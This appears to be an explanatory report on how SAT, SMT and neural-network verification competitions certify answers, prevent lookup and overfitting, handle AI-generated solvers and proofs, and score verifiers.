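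SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) keeps the rule for all main-track entrants but no longer requires them to use DRAT. They can choose among three proof checkers, DPR, GRAT and VeriPB, and the organisers provide formally verified checking. DPR extends DRAT. VeriPB works with inequalities between sums of zeros and ones, which makes it easier to justify some techniques that are awkward to express in clauses. For SAT, then, having a trustworthy checker for each format in use mattered more than agreeing on a single format.

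### When the standard and the checkers disagreed

For several years, most DRAT proofs in the competition probably violated the written definition of DRAT because of their `d` lines, which record clause deletions. For example, if a formula contains the clauses "x" and "x or y", a solver based on MiniSat records that x is true and then removes both clauses from memory, because neither adds any more information. It logs both deletions but continues to treat x as true. A checker that followed the log literally would stop treating x as true, so a later step that relied on x might fail.

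In practice the checkers ignored any instruction in the log to delete a *unit clause*, meaning one that currently forces a value, because doing so would have upset the data structures that make them fast. This deviation from the log cancelled out the solvers' own deviation, and Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo could not establish which came first.

To measure how common the problem was, they regenerated proofs using solvers and problems from the main track of the 2018 competition, then checked them with a new program, `rate`, that follows the written definition. Of 3,605 proofs, `rate` rejected 2,762, or 77 per cent, and verified 839. On the other four, it ran out of time or memory or met a number too large for it to handle. An earlier test by Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe had rejected more than half of 44 proofs, while the standard checker accepted them.

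A bug in `rate` could have produced the same figures, so Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo had it write a certificate for each rejection. Each certificate identifies the faulty step and lists a set of values at which unit propagation stops without finding a contradiction. A separate program confirmed all 2,762 rejections. A patch that first enabled MiniSat to print proofs had caused them, and 30 of the 36 solvers in the 2018 competition were based on MiniSat.

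None of this made the accepted answers wrong, and Rebola-Pardo and Biere explain why with a short theorem. A correct refutation of the original formula proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, however the checker altered the solver's proof to get it, and whether or not the solver's proof was correct. Ignoring certain deletions is one such alteration.

The mismatch can still lead a checker to reject a proof that is correct by the written definition. For example, a proof might delete the clause `-1` and then add `1` by the RAT rule. This is valid as written, but a checker that ignores the deletion still has `-1` and may reject the addition of `1`. Programs that use proofs for other purposes also have to know which version a proof follows. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo supplied small patches for the solvers and showed that `rate` was about as fast as existing checkers, so speed was no longer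 a reason to depart from the standard.

Three quarters of the files broke DRAT's written rules. This did no harm, because "this formula has no solution" has a meaning that doesn't depend on DRAT, and a theorem shows that the checks actually performed were enough to establish it. But if an AI developer and an auditor interpret a field called "harmful response rate" differently, no theorem will show that the conclusion holds anyway.

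### SMT without a common proof format

SMT solvers have no counterpart to DRAT that everyone uses. A proof for Weber's small file, for example, needs one rule for applying a statement about every y to x and another for combining inequalities. Strings, arrays and floating-point numbers need further rules, and a complete proof must also justify the many ways solvers simplify formulas. SMT-LIB does not specify a proof format, so developers have designed their own. Alethe, which began with the solver veriT, lists proof steps that refer to a fixed set of rules. LFSC instead lets developers define the rules in a form that a general checker can read. The solver cvc5 can write proofs in both formats and in one of its own.

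In 2022, SMT-COMP introduced an experimental track to encourage proofs. The 2023 rules, *18th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2023)* (Bobot, Bromberger and Hoenicke, 2023), call it the Proof Exhibition Track. Each team submitted a solver with a checker for its own proof format, and a panel of experts assessed them without scores or a ranking. The organisers wrote that they were "still far away from a common proof format". The first exhibition had also produced 800 gigabytes of output, mostly from a few combinations of solver and problem, so they reduced the number of problems.

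A checker in this track could report that a proof was valid, invalid or "holey", meaning that the checker had found no error but had left some steps unchecked. The panel was to consider how much code the checker shared with the solver, whether each new release of the solver would require a new checker, and whether the checker confirmed that the proof was about the right problem. If a checker never reads the original file, it can't detect that a flawless proof is for a different formula and therefore worthless.

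The 2026 SMT competition has five tracks, none of them for proofs, according to its rules, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026). In one track, a program checks the models that solvers supply. In another, solvers have to pick out a subset of the assertions that is already contradictory, and the subset passes only if more of the other solvers answer `unsat` than `sat` when given it. In the main track, when the correct answer is unknown, the organisers accept a solver's answer unless another reliable solver disagrees, in which case they drop the problem. So if only one solver answers such a problem, it can earn a point for a wrong `unsat`. The SAT competition requires proofs to prevent this.

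Many SMT solvers contain a SAT solver that directs the search, which makes part of the SMT answer easier to certify. Fazekas and colleagues checked proofs for that part and mention continuing work to make SMT as trusted as SAT.

### A proof that nobody had understood

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. Mathematicians had to decide whether to believe the proof without being able to question its producer. Roughly, the conjecture states that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

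The release included a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. Lean's kernel, which does the final checking, plays the same role as a certified LRAT checker. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that "we're pretty sure that it's a proof" and pointed to the Lean certificate, although apparently no human had yet understood the proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, could not read the accompanying paper without help from AI.

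Lean code gave readers a reason to trust results in OpenAI's release, but much of the release had none. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, counts 722 papers in the release and says about 45 per cent came with some Lean code. Because of a sign error, OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

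Lean code can still mislead. The kernel can have bugs, and earlier in 2026 Lean's developers had to fix one that affected soundness. A more common worry is that the code may prove a different theorem from the one in the title, perhaps because a definition is slightly wrong or the code assumes something it should prove. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote of an earlier set of OpenAI results that the kernel removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem.

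In the SAT competition, this risk is small because the organisers choose the formula and the entrant supplies only the proof. OpenAI supplied both the formal statements and the proofs, so someone independent has to read the statements and the definitions behind them, though that is much less work than following the proofs. Xena recommends a set of tests for AI-generated Lean code before anyone relies on it, and noted in mid-November that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's release.

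## How were solver benchmarks overfitted or gamed, and which defences worked?

A certificate shows that an answer is right, but not that the solver worked it out or would do well on other problems. People nevertheless use competition results to predict how solvers will do on new problems. These predictions are unreliable if an entrant stored the answers in advance, if the problems are a poor sample of what users need solved, or if developers overfitted their solver, meaning that they improved it more on known problems than on new ones. Storing answers is cheating, but tuning a solver on known problems is not, and SMT-COMP openly encourages it.

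### The solver that looked up its answers

Most files in the SMT-LIB library state the correct answer, so someone could enter SMT-COMP with a program that recognises each file and prints the stored answer. The rules forbid this, and since 2011 the organisers have also scrambled each file before the solvers receive it.

The scrambler removes comments and renames everything in order of appearance, as x1, x2 and so on. It shuffles the declarations, the assertions, and the arguments of operations such as addition, where order doesn't matter. It also turns round about half of the inequalities, so that a < b becomes b > a. None of this changes the answer. Weber shows the effect on the small file about f(x, x):

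| Original assertion | Scrambled | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| `(forall ((y Int)) (< (f y y) y))` | `(forall ((x3 Int)) (> x3 (x1 x3 x3)))` | `(forall ((x3 Int)) (< (x1 x3 x3) x3))` |
| `(> x 0)` | `(> x2 0)` | `(< 0 x2)` |
| `(> (f x x) (* 2 x))` | `(< (* x2 2) (x1 x2 x2))` | `(< (* 2 x2) (x1 x2 x2))` |

The scrambled file also lists the three assertions in reverse order. To undo these changes, Weber wrote a normaliser that sorts wherever the scrambler shuffles. The last column shows one possible result, with every inequality written as "<" and numbers placed before names. The original file and every scrambled version normalise to the same file. This works because the new names are predictable. For example, f always becomes x1 because it comes first in the original.

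Weber normalised all 154,238 problems from the main track of the 2015 competition and stored each answer with a hash of its problem, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The "solver" then ran on the scrambled problems with the same platform and time limit as the real entrants. It normalised each file, computed the hash and looked up the answer.

Every answer was right. No problem took longer than 37 seconds, and the whole set took 7,729 seconds. Weber compared this with the fastest real solver for each problem. Together, those solvers took 1,721,874 seconds, about 223 times as long, and ran out of time on 482 problems.

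The program was only a demonstration, and nobody entered it in a competition. Weber saw no reason to believe anyone had ever cheated this way. Winners gain little except their colleagues' respect, which a lookup table would not earn, and most entrants publish their source code.

### Harder scrambling, proofs and secret draws

Weber fixed this by also shuffling the new names, so that f might become x3 in one scrambled copy and x2 in another. Sorting the copies no longer produces the same file, because the sorted order depends on the names.

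Weber also proved that recognising a scrambled file is now as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines are identical apart from their labels. Half of the proof converts any network into an SMT-LIB file with one true/false variable for each point and, for each line, an assertion that the variables at its two ends are equal. Two networks match if and only if their files are scrambled versions of each other. A fast method that always recognised scrambled files would therefore also solve graph isomorphism quickly, and when Weber wrote, nobody knew a method that was fast on every network.

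The theorem is a limited guarantee because it concerns the hardest cases, and Weber concedes that the files in the library may well be easy to match in practice. A cheat could also narrow the search by counting the variables and assertions in a file, since shuffling doesn't change those numbers. The repaired scrambler was 28 per cent slower. Weber expected the 2016 competition to adopt it, but still thought the organisers might have to rely more on social pressure and open code than on scrambling.

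More drastic scrambling would distort the competition. The order of variables in a file often reflects the structure of the original problem, which helps a solver make good first guesses. *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs* (Biere and Heule, 2019) reports that the SAT competition shuffled its problems completely in 2003, and that the same solver could take a very different time on the shuffled copy than on the original. The organisers later stopped shuffling problems this way.

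The SAT competition has a better defence against lookup, because its main track requires proofs. A cheat would have to store a whole proof for every unsatisfiable problem instead of the single word `unsat`. Biere and Heule consider this extremely difficult and knew of no attempt. The defence does not cover the parallel track, where SAT Competition's list for 2026, *Competition Tracks*, requires a model for `sat` but no proof for `unsat`.

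Checking proofs may still reduce the performance of parallel solvers. Mallob, which won that track, also competed in a version that checks its proofs as it runs. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from the research group behind Mallob, describes this version as significantly weaker overall, though it also used a different underlying solver.

In 2020 the SAT competition had a No-Limits track for entrants that did not meet the main track's conditions, such as those with secret source code. Because a secret program could contain a lookup table, the organisers scored this track only on problems submitted that year. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that the top solvers were the same as in the main track. This suggests that leaving out the old problems made little difference to the ranking, though it can't show whether any one solver had overfitted to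 them. The 2026 competition instead has an Experimental Track for techniques that can't yet produce certificates. Its entrants win an award only if they beat one of the top three solvers in the main track.

SMT-COMP doesn't require proofs, so it relies on scrambling, the ban on lookup and random selection of problems. In 2026, the random seed for selection and scrambling combined numbers supplied by the entrants with the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index after the deadline. This prevents the organisers from picking a seed that favours someone, and entrants can't know in advance which problems will be selected, although they do know the library the problems will come from.

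### Tuning to known problems

Competitions could not sensibly ban tuning, because developers have to test their solvers on something. Biere and Heule point out that tuning can amount to accidental lookup. If developers keep the settings that solve the most known problems, those settings may in effect store good guesses for those particular formulas. A solver tuned this way should do worse on a shuffled copy of a known problem than on the original.

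They wrote a tool to test how much shuffling matters. It renumbers variables, reorders clauses and flips variables, which means swapping true and false for a variable throughout the formula. For example, if variables 1 and 3 trade places and variable 2 is flipped, the clause `1 2 -3` becomes `3 -2 -1`. Users can set how far clauses and variables may move, from 1 per cent of the list to anywhere in it. They ran seven leading solvers from 2017, each from a different team, on 20 versions of each of 849 problems, including the original. The runs took more than 12 years of processor time.

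| Problems solved | Original files | Average over the 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 main track, 350 problems: Maple LCM Dist | 208 | 204 |
| 2017 main track: MapleCOMSPS | 184 | 183 |
| 2017 main track: CaDiCaL | 180 | 175 |
| 2016 application track, 299 problems: CaDiCaL | 154 | 146 |
| 2016 application track: Maple LCM Dist | 152 | 147 |
| 2016 application track: MapleCOMSPS | 147 | 145 |

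On the 2017 problems, the ranking hardly changed, and the same solvers came first and last in all 20 versions. The 2016 application track was closer. CaDiCaL solved two more of the original files than Maple LCM Dist but slightly fewer on average, so the winner depended on the shuffle and the scoring rule. Shuffling can therefore change who wins a close contest, though probably not a clear one.

Individual scores moved more than the rankings did. Glucose solved 171 of the original problems from 2017 and 181 after a mild reordering of the clauses. Many papers present ten more solved problems as evidence that a new technique works, but here the solver had not changed. Biere and Heule suggest that authors run the old solver on several copies of the problems, each reshuffled with a different random seed, and show that the new technique solves more problems than any of those runs.

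The experiment also gave a hint of overfitting. After shuffling, the seven solvers solved on average about four fewer problems from the 2016 application set and two fewer from the 2017 set. Overfitting could explain the difference, because developers had been able to tune on the 2016 problems before the 2017 competition, but Biere and Heule say it could be a coincidence. Their results on the 200 hand-made problems from 2016 support that caution, because the solvers did about as well on the shuffled copies as on the originals, even though those problems were just as old.

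A more direct test is to tune a solver heavily on one year's problems and then run it on the next year's. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, using AI coding agents that rewrote solvers from the 2024 competition over 70 rounds, with feedback only from the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, the three best resulting solvers solved 347, 345 and 344, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines.

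So even very intensive tuning on a known set can carry over to new problems. A lead of 10 to 13 problems is not much larger than what Glucose gained from a reshuffle, and the three solvers are closely related, so their results are not independent confirmations. But the new solvers did not fall behind the 2025 winner, as they should have if the agents had mostly learned the quirks of the 2024 problems.

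### A lopsided library

Near-copies can distort a ranking even when nobody has tuned a solver to the benchmark, because a solver that handles one of them well gets credit repeatedly. Weber's normaliser proved useful for finding them. Of the 196,375 single-question problems then in the SMT library, 21,084 were exact duplicates, and one file appeared 885 times under different names. When Weber also counted files with the same normalised form, the number of duplicates rose to 30,799, and the largest group had 1,499 members. In 119 cases, a problem with no known answer matched one with a known answer, which supplied the missing result.

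Even without duplicates, a few contributors can dominate a collection, since a script can generate hundreds of similar problems as easily as ten. In 2020, two contributors supplied 393 and 187 of the 1,260 new problems submitted to the SAT competition, or 46 per cent in total. The organisers took at most 14 problems per author, so these two supplied only 28 of the 300 new problems in the main set. *Benchmarks selection*, from the related Pseudo-Boolean Competition, describes a similar limit of 5 per cent per submitter, which nobody reached in 2026.

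SMT-COMP mainly limits how many problems each logic as a whole contributes. Under the 2026 rules, a logic with up to 300 problems contributes all of them, one with 1,000 contributes 500, and one with 100,000 contributes 10,400. The overall ranking also limits the weight of large divisions, so a division with 10,000 problems counts only twice as much as one with 100. Within a logic, the organisers first take one problem from each new family (a group of problems from the same source), then draw the rest mostly at random. A family that makes up most of a logic will therefore make up most of the selection, unless the organisers use their discretion to reduce it.

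They also leave out problems that every solver answered in under a second in previous years. This saves computing time and makes the remaining set more useful for distinguishing between solvers, but it doesn't reduce tuning.

While analysing the 2021 results, the organisers found thousands of problems filed under logics that did not allow the operations they used. SMT-COMP (2021) lists 3,971 problems in linear arithmetic logics that used integer division, remainders or products of variables, 2,581 of them in the logic UFDTLIRA. Another 168 floating-point problems used a conversion from real numbers that their logics do not allow, and 44 problems in a quantifier-free logic contained quantifiers.

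About half of the arithmetic problems had already been selected for the competition. A correct solver built strictly for linear arithmetic could fail on them, so the organisers removed them from the scoring. They kept a family of quantifier-free problems filed under a logic that allows quantifiers, because those files were valid, though oddly placed. A program can check exactly whether a file stays within its logic, yet thousands of files had entered the library with the wrong label. A precise format prevents such errors only if someone runs the check before accepting the file.

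### New problems every year

New problems are the best defence against both lookup and overfitting, because nobody can store the answer to an unseen problem or tune a solver to it. Since 2017 the SAT Competition has required entrants to submit new problems. The 2026 rules, *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, require each main-track team to submit 20 problems that no previous competition has used. At least ten must be of reasonable difficulty, which means that MiniSat takes more than a minute to solve them and the team's own solver takes less than an hour.

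In 2020, the SAT Competition's main set consisted of 300 new problems and 100 old ones. According to *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024), the 2024 set had the same proportions, but only 195 of its 300 unused problems were submitted that year. The other 105 were submitted in 2022 and 2023, so some people may have seen them before.

The rule's weakness is that teams know their own problems and could submit ones that suit their solver. The condition on difficulty even requires that their solver can handle some of them. The limit per author keeps this advantage small but doesn't remove it. In 2020, the winner solved 264 problems and the runner-up 253, and that gap of 11 is smaller than one author's maximum of 14. To exploit this fully, a team would need 14 problems that it could solve and its main rival could not, and nothing suggests that any team did this.

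SMT-COMP has taken nearly the opposite approach. In 2026 it drew its problems from the 2025 release of the library. Winterer and colleagues explain that this gives all participants the same exposure to the problems, so a team can't gain an advantage by adding some to the library shortly before the contest. But every team has had time to tune its solver on every problem, so the results are weaker evidence of how the solvers would do on new ones.

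New problems are hard to find, and a problem stops being new once it has been used. A speaker from the planning competition, where programs work out sequences of actions, told a seminar of competition organisers in October 2025 that a published problem domain is "effectively burned". *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, the seminar's report by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, warns that repeated use of unrepresentative sets encourages overfitting. The organisers had no general solution and listed reducing overfitting among the questions that still need research.

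### Solvers built from other solvers

A team can also climb the rankings by repackaging other people's work, for example in a portfolio, which combines several existing solvers and relies on at least one of them doing well on each problem. The SAT competition bans portfolios of solvers from different groups, except in its cloud track, but allows combinations of genuinely different methods. SMT-COMP bans such portfolios outside its parallel track. Froleyks and colleagues say the SAT rule is meant to encourage people to write new solvers, but the rule does not make overfitting less likely.

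Entrants can also game a competition by making a small change to a winning solver. SMT-COMP's 2026 rules call a solver *derived* if it extends another group's solver. Entrants must now publish a derived solver's source code, and it can win a division only if it improves on the original's PAR-2 score by at least 10 per cent. PAR-2 adds up the solving times and counts each unsolved problem as twice the time limit, so lower is better.

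Biere and Heule's data suggest that 10 per cent is a sensible threshold. The standard deviation of each solver's PAR-2 score over the 20 versions of the 2017 problems was 1 to 4 per cent of its average. A lucky seed would therefore rarely produce a 10 per cent improvement, although these were SAT problems and SMT solvers may vary more. Tuning on the public library might produce an improvement that large, so the rule guards against noise and undeserved credit more than against overfitting.

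Limits on the number of entries also reduce the role of luck, because a team that enters many slightly different versions can expect one to do well by chance. The SAT competition allows each person to co-author at most four solvers in the main track. SMT-COMP encourages teams to enter no more than two solvers per category and requires them to justify the differences between their solvers.

### Solvers written by AI

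Coding agents can produce and test variants of a solver much faster than people can, which makes both tuning and small modifications easier. They can also introduce errors, but many of these are easy to catch because the answers are exact. Yu and colleagues report that four of their agents' versions failed checks of answers or proofs, and that their system discarded them automatically.

Participants in the 2025 seminar expected AI-written solvers to become a concern soon, and its panel generally preferred special tracks to bans. The SAT Competition took this approach in 2026, setting up separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, with their own awards. Entrants in these sub-tracks must follow the same rules as everyone else, including the main track's proof requirement, but they can't win the regular prizes. The list of tracks doesn't define how much AI help makes a solver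 "AI-generated" or "AI-tuned", which will be hard to judge when many programmers use AI for ordinary coding.

SMT-COMP's 2026 rules do not mention AI. If AI agents modify another group's solver, the result counts as derived, so its submitters must publish the code and meet the 10 per cent threshold. A solver that AI wrote from scratch could compete for the main prizes like any other.

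## What happened when the same approach was applied to neural networks?

Researchers who verify neural networks copied most of what had worked for SAT and SMT: common file formats, a public collection of problems and a yearly competition. Their programs, called verifiers, try to prove that a trained network has a stated property or to find a counterexample. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that before 2020 each verifier had its own format for networks and properties.

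The competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020 with eight teams and no winner. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the teams used their own machines, with between 4 and 40 processors, so their results were not comparable. From 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost. They also required two formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the property.

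### One network, one property

An ONNX file stores a neural network as a graph of arithmetic operations, together with the numbers learned in training. Developers also use ONNX files to run networks, so a verifier can read the same file that a product uses. VNN-LIB uses syntax from SMT-LIB.

Suppose a network takes one number x and has two outputs, ReLU(2x) and ReLU(x + 0.5). ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in the networks that people verify, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others alone. The developer wants the first output to be larger whenever x is within 0.1 of 1. As in SMT, the file describes a counterexample:

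```
(assert (>= X0 0.9))
(assert (<= X0 1.1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

X0 is the input, and Y0 and Y1 are the outputs. For positive x, ReLU changes nothing, so the first output minus the second is 2x − (x + 0.5), or x − 0.5. This is at least 0.4 in this range, so no counterexample exists. The answer is therefore `unsat`, which means the property holds. If the developer allows x to be within 0.6 of 1, the answer is `sat`, because x = 0.45 gives outputs of 0.9 and 0.95.

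Larger properties have the same form. For a classifier of road signs, each pixel is an input with its own range, and the outputs are scores for the possible labels. ACAS Xu is a set of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One of its properties is that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never rates a sharp left or right turn as the worst option.

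Real networks have too many ReLUs to simplify the formula by hand, so most verifiers calculate bounds. For x between 0.9 and 1.1, the first output lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and the second between 1.4 and 1.6, which proves the property. For x between 0.8 and 1.2, the ranges are 1.6 to 2.4 and 1.3 to 1.7. These overlap, so the method can't prove the property, although it still holds. The bounds are loose because they ignore that both outputs depend on the same x.

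A verifier can then split the problem at x = 1. For x up to 1, the ranges are 1.6 to 2.0 and 1.3 to 1.5. For x above 1, they are 2.0 to 2.4 and 1.5 to 1.7, so both halves pass. This method is called branch and bound. Better methods also track how each output depends on x, which tightens the bounds and reduces the number of splits. But the number of splits can still grow exponentially, since verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, like SAT.

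### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left open

The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds that the first version had no number types and no mathematical definition of what a file means, so nobody could prove that a verifier answered the question in the file.

VNN-LIB 1.0 also covered only one network with one input and one output, and people worked around its limits by altering the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes some benchmarks that did this. In one, for an aircraft taxiing system, the permitted output depends on the input. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express this, so the designers added a connection that copies the input to the output. In another, about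 power grids, the rules involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so the designers built the rules into the network. The verifier then checks a file that nobody would deploy, which defeats much of the purpose of reading ONNX directly.

In version 2.0, the small example becomes, after a line giving the version:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
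(assert (>= X[0] 0.9))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.1))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

The label `float32` means 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the brackets give the number of values. A file can now declare several networks, or the same network twice. With two copies, users can check whether a larger input ever produces a smaller output. They can also compare a network with a retrained or compressed version, or refer to values in its hidden layers.

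Roy and colleagues also define the meaning of every query, and wrote the whole definition in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that it is consistent. The definition has one large gap, which they acknowledge. An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem, but a VNN-LIB file refers to a network in ONNX, which has no formal semantics. A working group was formed in 2024 to write a formal semantics for part of ONNX, but it had announced no release date by 2026.

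Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must supply, including its number types and the exact function each network computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. If someone supplies these definitions for a version of ONNX, every query about a network in that version has an exact meaning. Until then, what counts as a network's output depends in practice on the software that runs it.

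Adoption of version 2.0 was quick. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition came in both versions 1.0 and 2.0, and four in the extended track came only in 2.0. Tools given input they didn't support fell back on version 1.0 where possible. The organisers hope to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools, because Stony Brook and Vanderbilt universities entered two each. That was up from 2025, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools.

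In VNN-COMP, a benchmark is a set of related problems, such as 200 pictures for the same classifier. Benchmarks that get votes from at least half of the entrants go into the regular track, and others with at least one vote go into the extended track, which is ranked separately. The entrants therefore largely choose what they are ranked on, and benchmarks that few tools can handle may end up in the extended track.

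A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for a timeout or `unknown`. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. The maximum in the regular track was therefore 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
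| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
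| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

NeuralSAT lost third place to PyRAT because of the penalty for wrong answers. On one benchmark it gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, for a total of −3,270 points, which counted as a score of zero. If it had printed `unknown` in those 86 cases, it would have finished just ahead of PyRAT.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. In 2021 they settled disagreements between tools by majority vote, so a bug shared by several tools could have made a wrong answer count as correct. Since 2022, a tool that reports a violation has had to supply a working counterexample, or its answer counts as wrong. Agate got 955 errors under this rule because a last-minute bug had spoiled its counterexamples.

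α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, has won every year since 2021. The runner-up is more surprising. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook made Vibecheck in two months by "vibe coding", directing the AI coding agent Claude Code and letting it write the program. It combines known techniques with what they call a "maybe new" branch-and-bound method. Bak also helped to organise the competition, but the results and scoring scripts are public. nnenum, an older tool from the same group, came eleventh.

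Results varied a lot between benchmarks, as α,β-CROWN's show:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SafeNLP, sorting sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, images | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
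| ViT, images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters (the numbers learned in training) is a poor predictor of how hard it is to prove a property of a network. The type of network and the size of the input range also affect the difficulty. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties.

### When two opposite answers could both be right

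Verifiers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the results of their arithmetic. With rounding, the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.00000005 to 1 twice gives exactly 1, while adding the two small numbers together first gives about 1.00000012. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on hardware that adds numbers in a different order.

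Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small amount, which changes the claim being checked. Suppose the claim about the two-output network covers x from 0.50001 to 1.5. The first output is larger throughout, so the claim is true. But at x = 0.50002 the outputs are 1.00004 and 1.00002, and a checker that allows an error of 0.0001 accepts this point as a counterexample. One tool could therefore prove the claim, another could refute it, and the organisers could in principle count both as correct.

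In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. They run each proposed counterexample through a fixed version of the standard ONNX software and check the output. If the output meets the conditions exactly, the counterexample stands, and any tool that reported `unsat` is wrong. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample still gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against tools that reported `unsat`. Two opposite answers can therefore still both earn points.

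Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Using one fixed software version makes the verdict repeatable, but that version also rounds, so a borderline counterexample may pass there and fail on another computer that runs the network.

VNN-LIB 2.0 has another partial remedy. An author can declare the numbers as `real` instead of `float32`, which allows the verifier to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the result may then be unsound for the network as it actually runs. They allowed this to avoid excluding the many existing verifiers that work that way. A reader of the file can now see which assumption its author accepted.

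### Can anyone check that a property holds?

A verifier is unsound if it can report that a property holds when it does not. Bugs and rounding errors can make even sophisticated verifiers unsound, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that attackers can exploit this. Some methods are designed to give answers without certainty. SobolBox samples the inputs and searches near the extremes, and its author describes its `unsat` answers as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A reader who sees only `unsat` can't tell whether the property was proved.

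Two of the 2026 benchmarks are designed to catch verifiers' errors. SAT ReLU turns 100 SAT formulas with known answers into networks. Each input stands for a variable, one output reaches 1 if the formula is true, and another rises above 0 if any input is neither 0 nor 1. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer and NeuralSAT gave eight.

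These tests can show that a tool is unsound, but not that a particular answer is correct. On the ViT benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while the overall winner proved only 123. ACT scored the full 100 points for this, about 15 per cent of its total. It may have an unusually good method for these networks, though it solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, against 160 for the winner, and ten of its answers elsewhere were wrong. The ViT benchmark's designers removed the problems for which a strong search found counterexamples, and they caution that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers. Nobody can tell from the published scores whether all 200 of ACT's answers are correct, because ACT did not have to supply proofs.

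As with SAT, a counterexample can be checked directly, but an `unsat` result needs a proof. In the small example with x between 0.9 and 1.1, a counterexample would have to satisfy 2x − (x + 0.5) ≤ 0 and 0.9 − x ≤ 0. Adding these gives 0.4 ≤ 0, which is false. The proof certificate only has to list how many times to use each inequality (once each here), and the checker does the addition.

For a larger network, the certificate is a tree that copies the verifier's search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a tree in which each branching point records a split into cases and each end point has a list of multipliers that proves its case impossible. Like SAT proofs, these trees can be enormous. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that recording one may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

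Rounding can also make the checker unreliable. Marabou, one of the first verifiers to produce proofs, came with a built-in checker that used floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Researchers have since built a certified checker. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of fractions, which a program can check without rounding.

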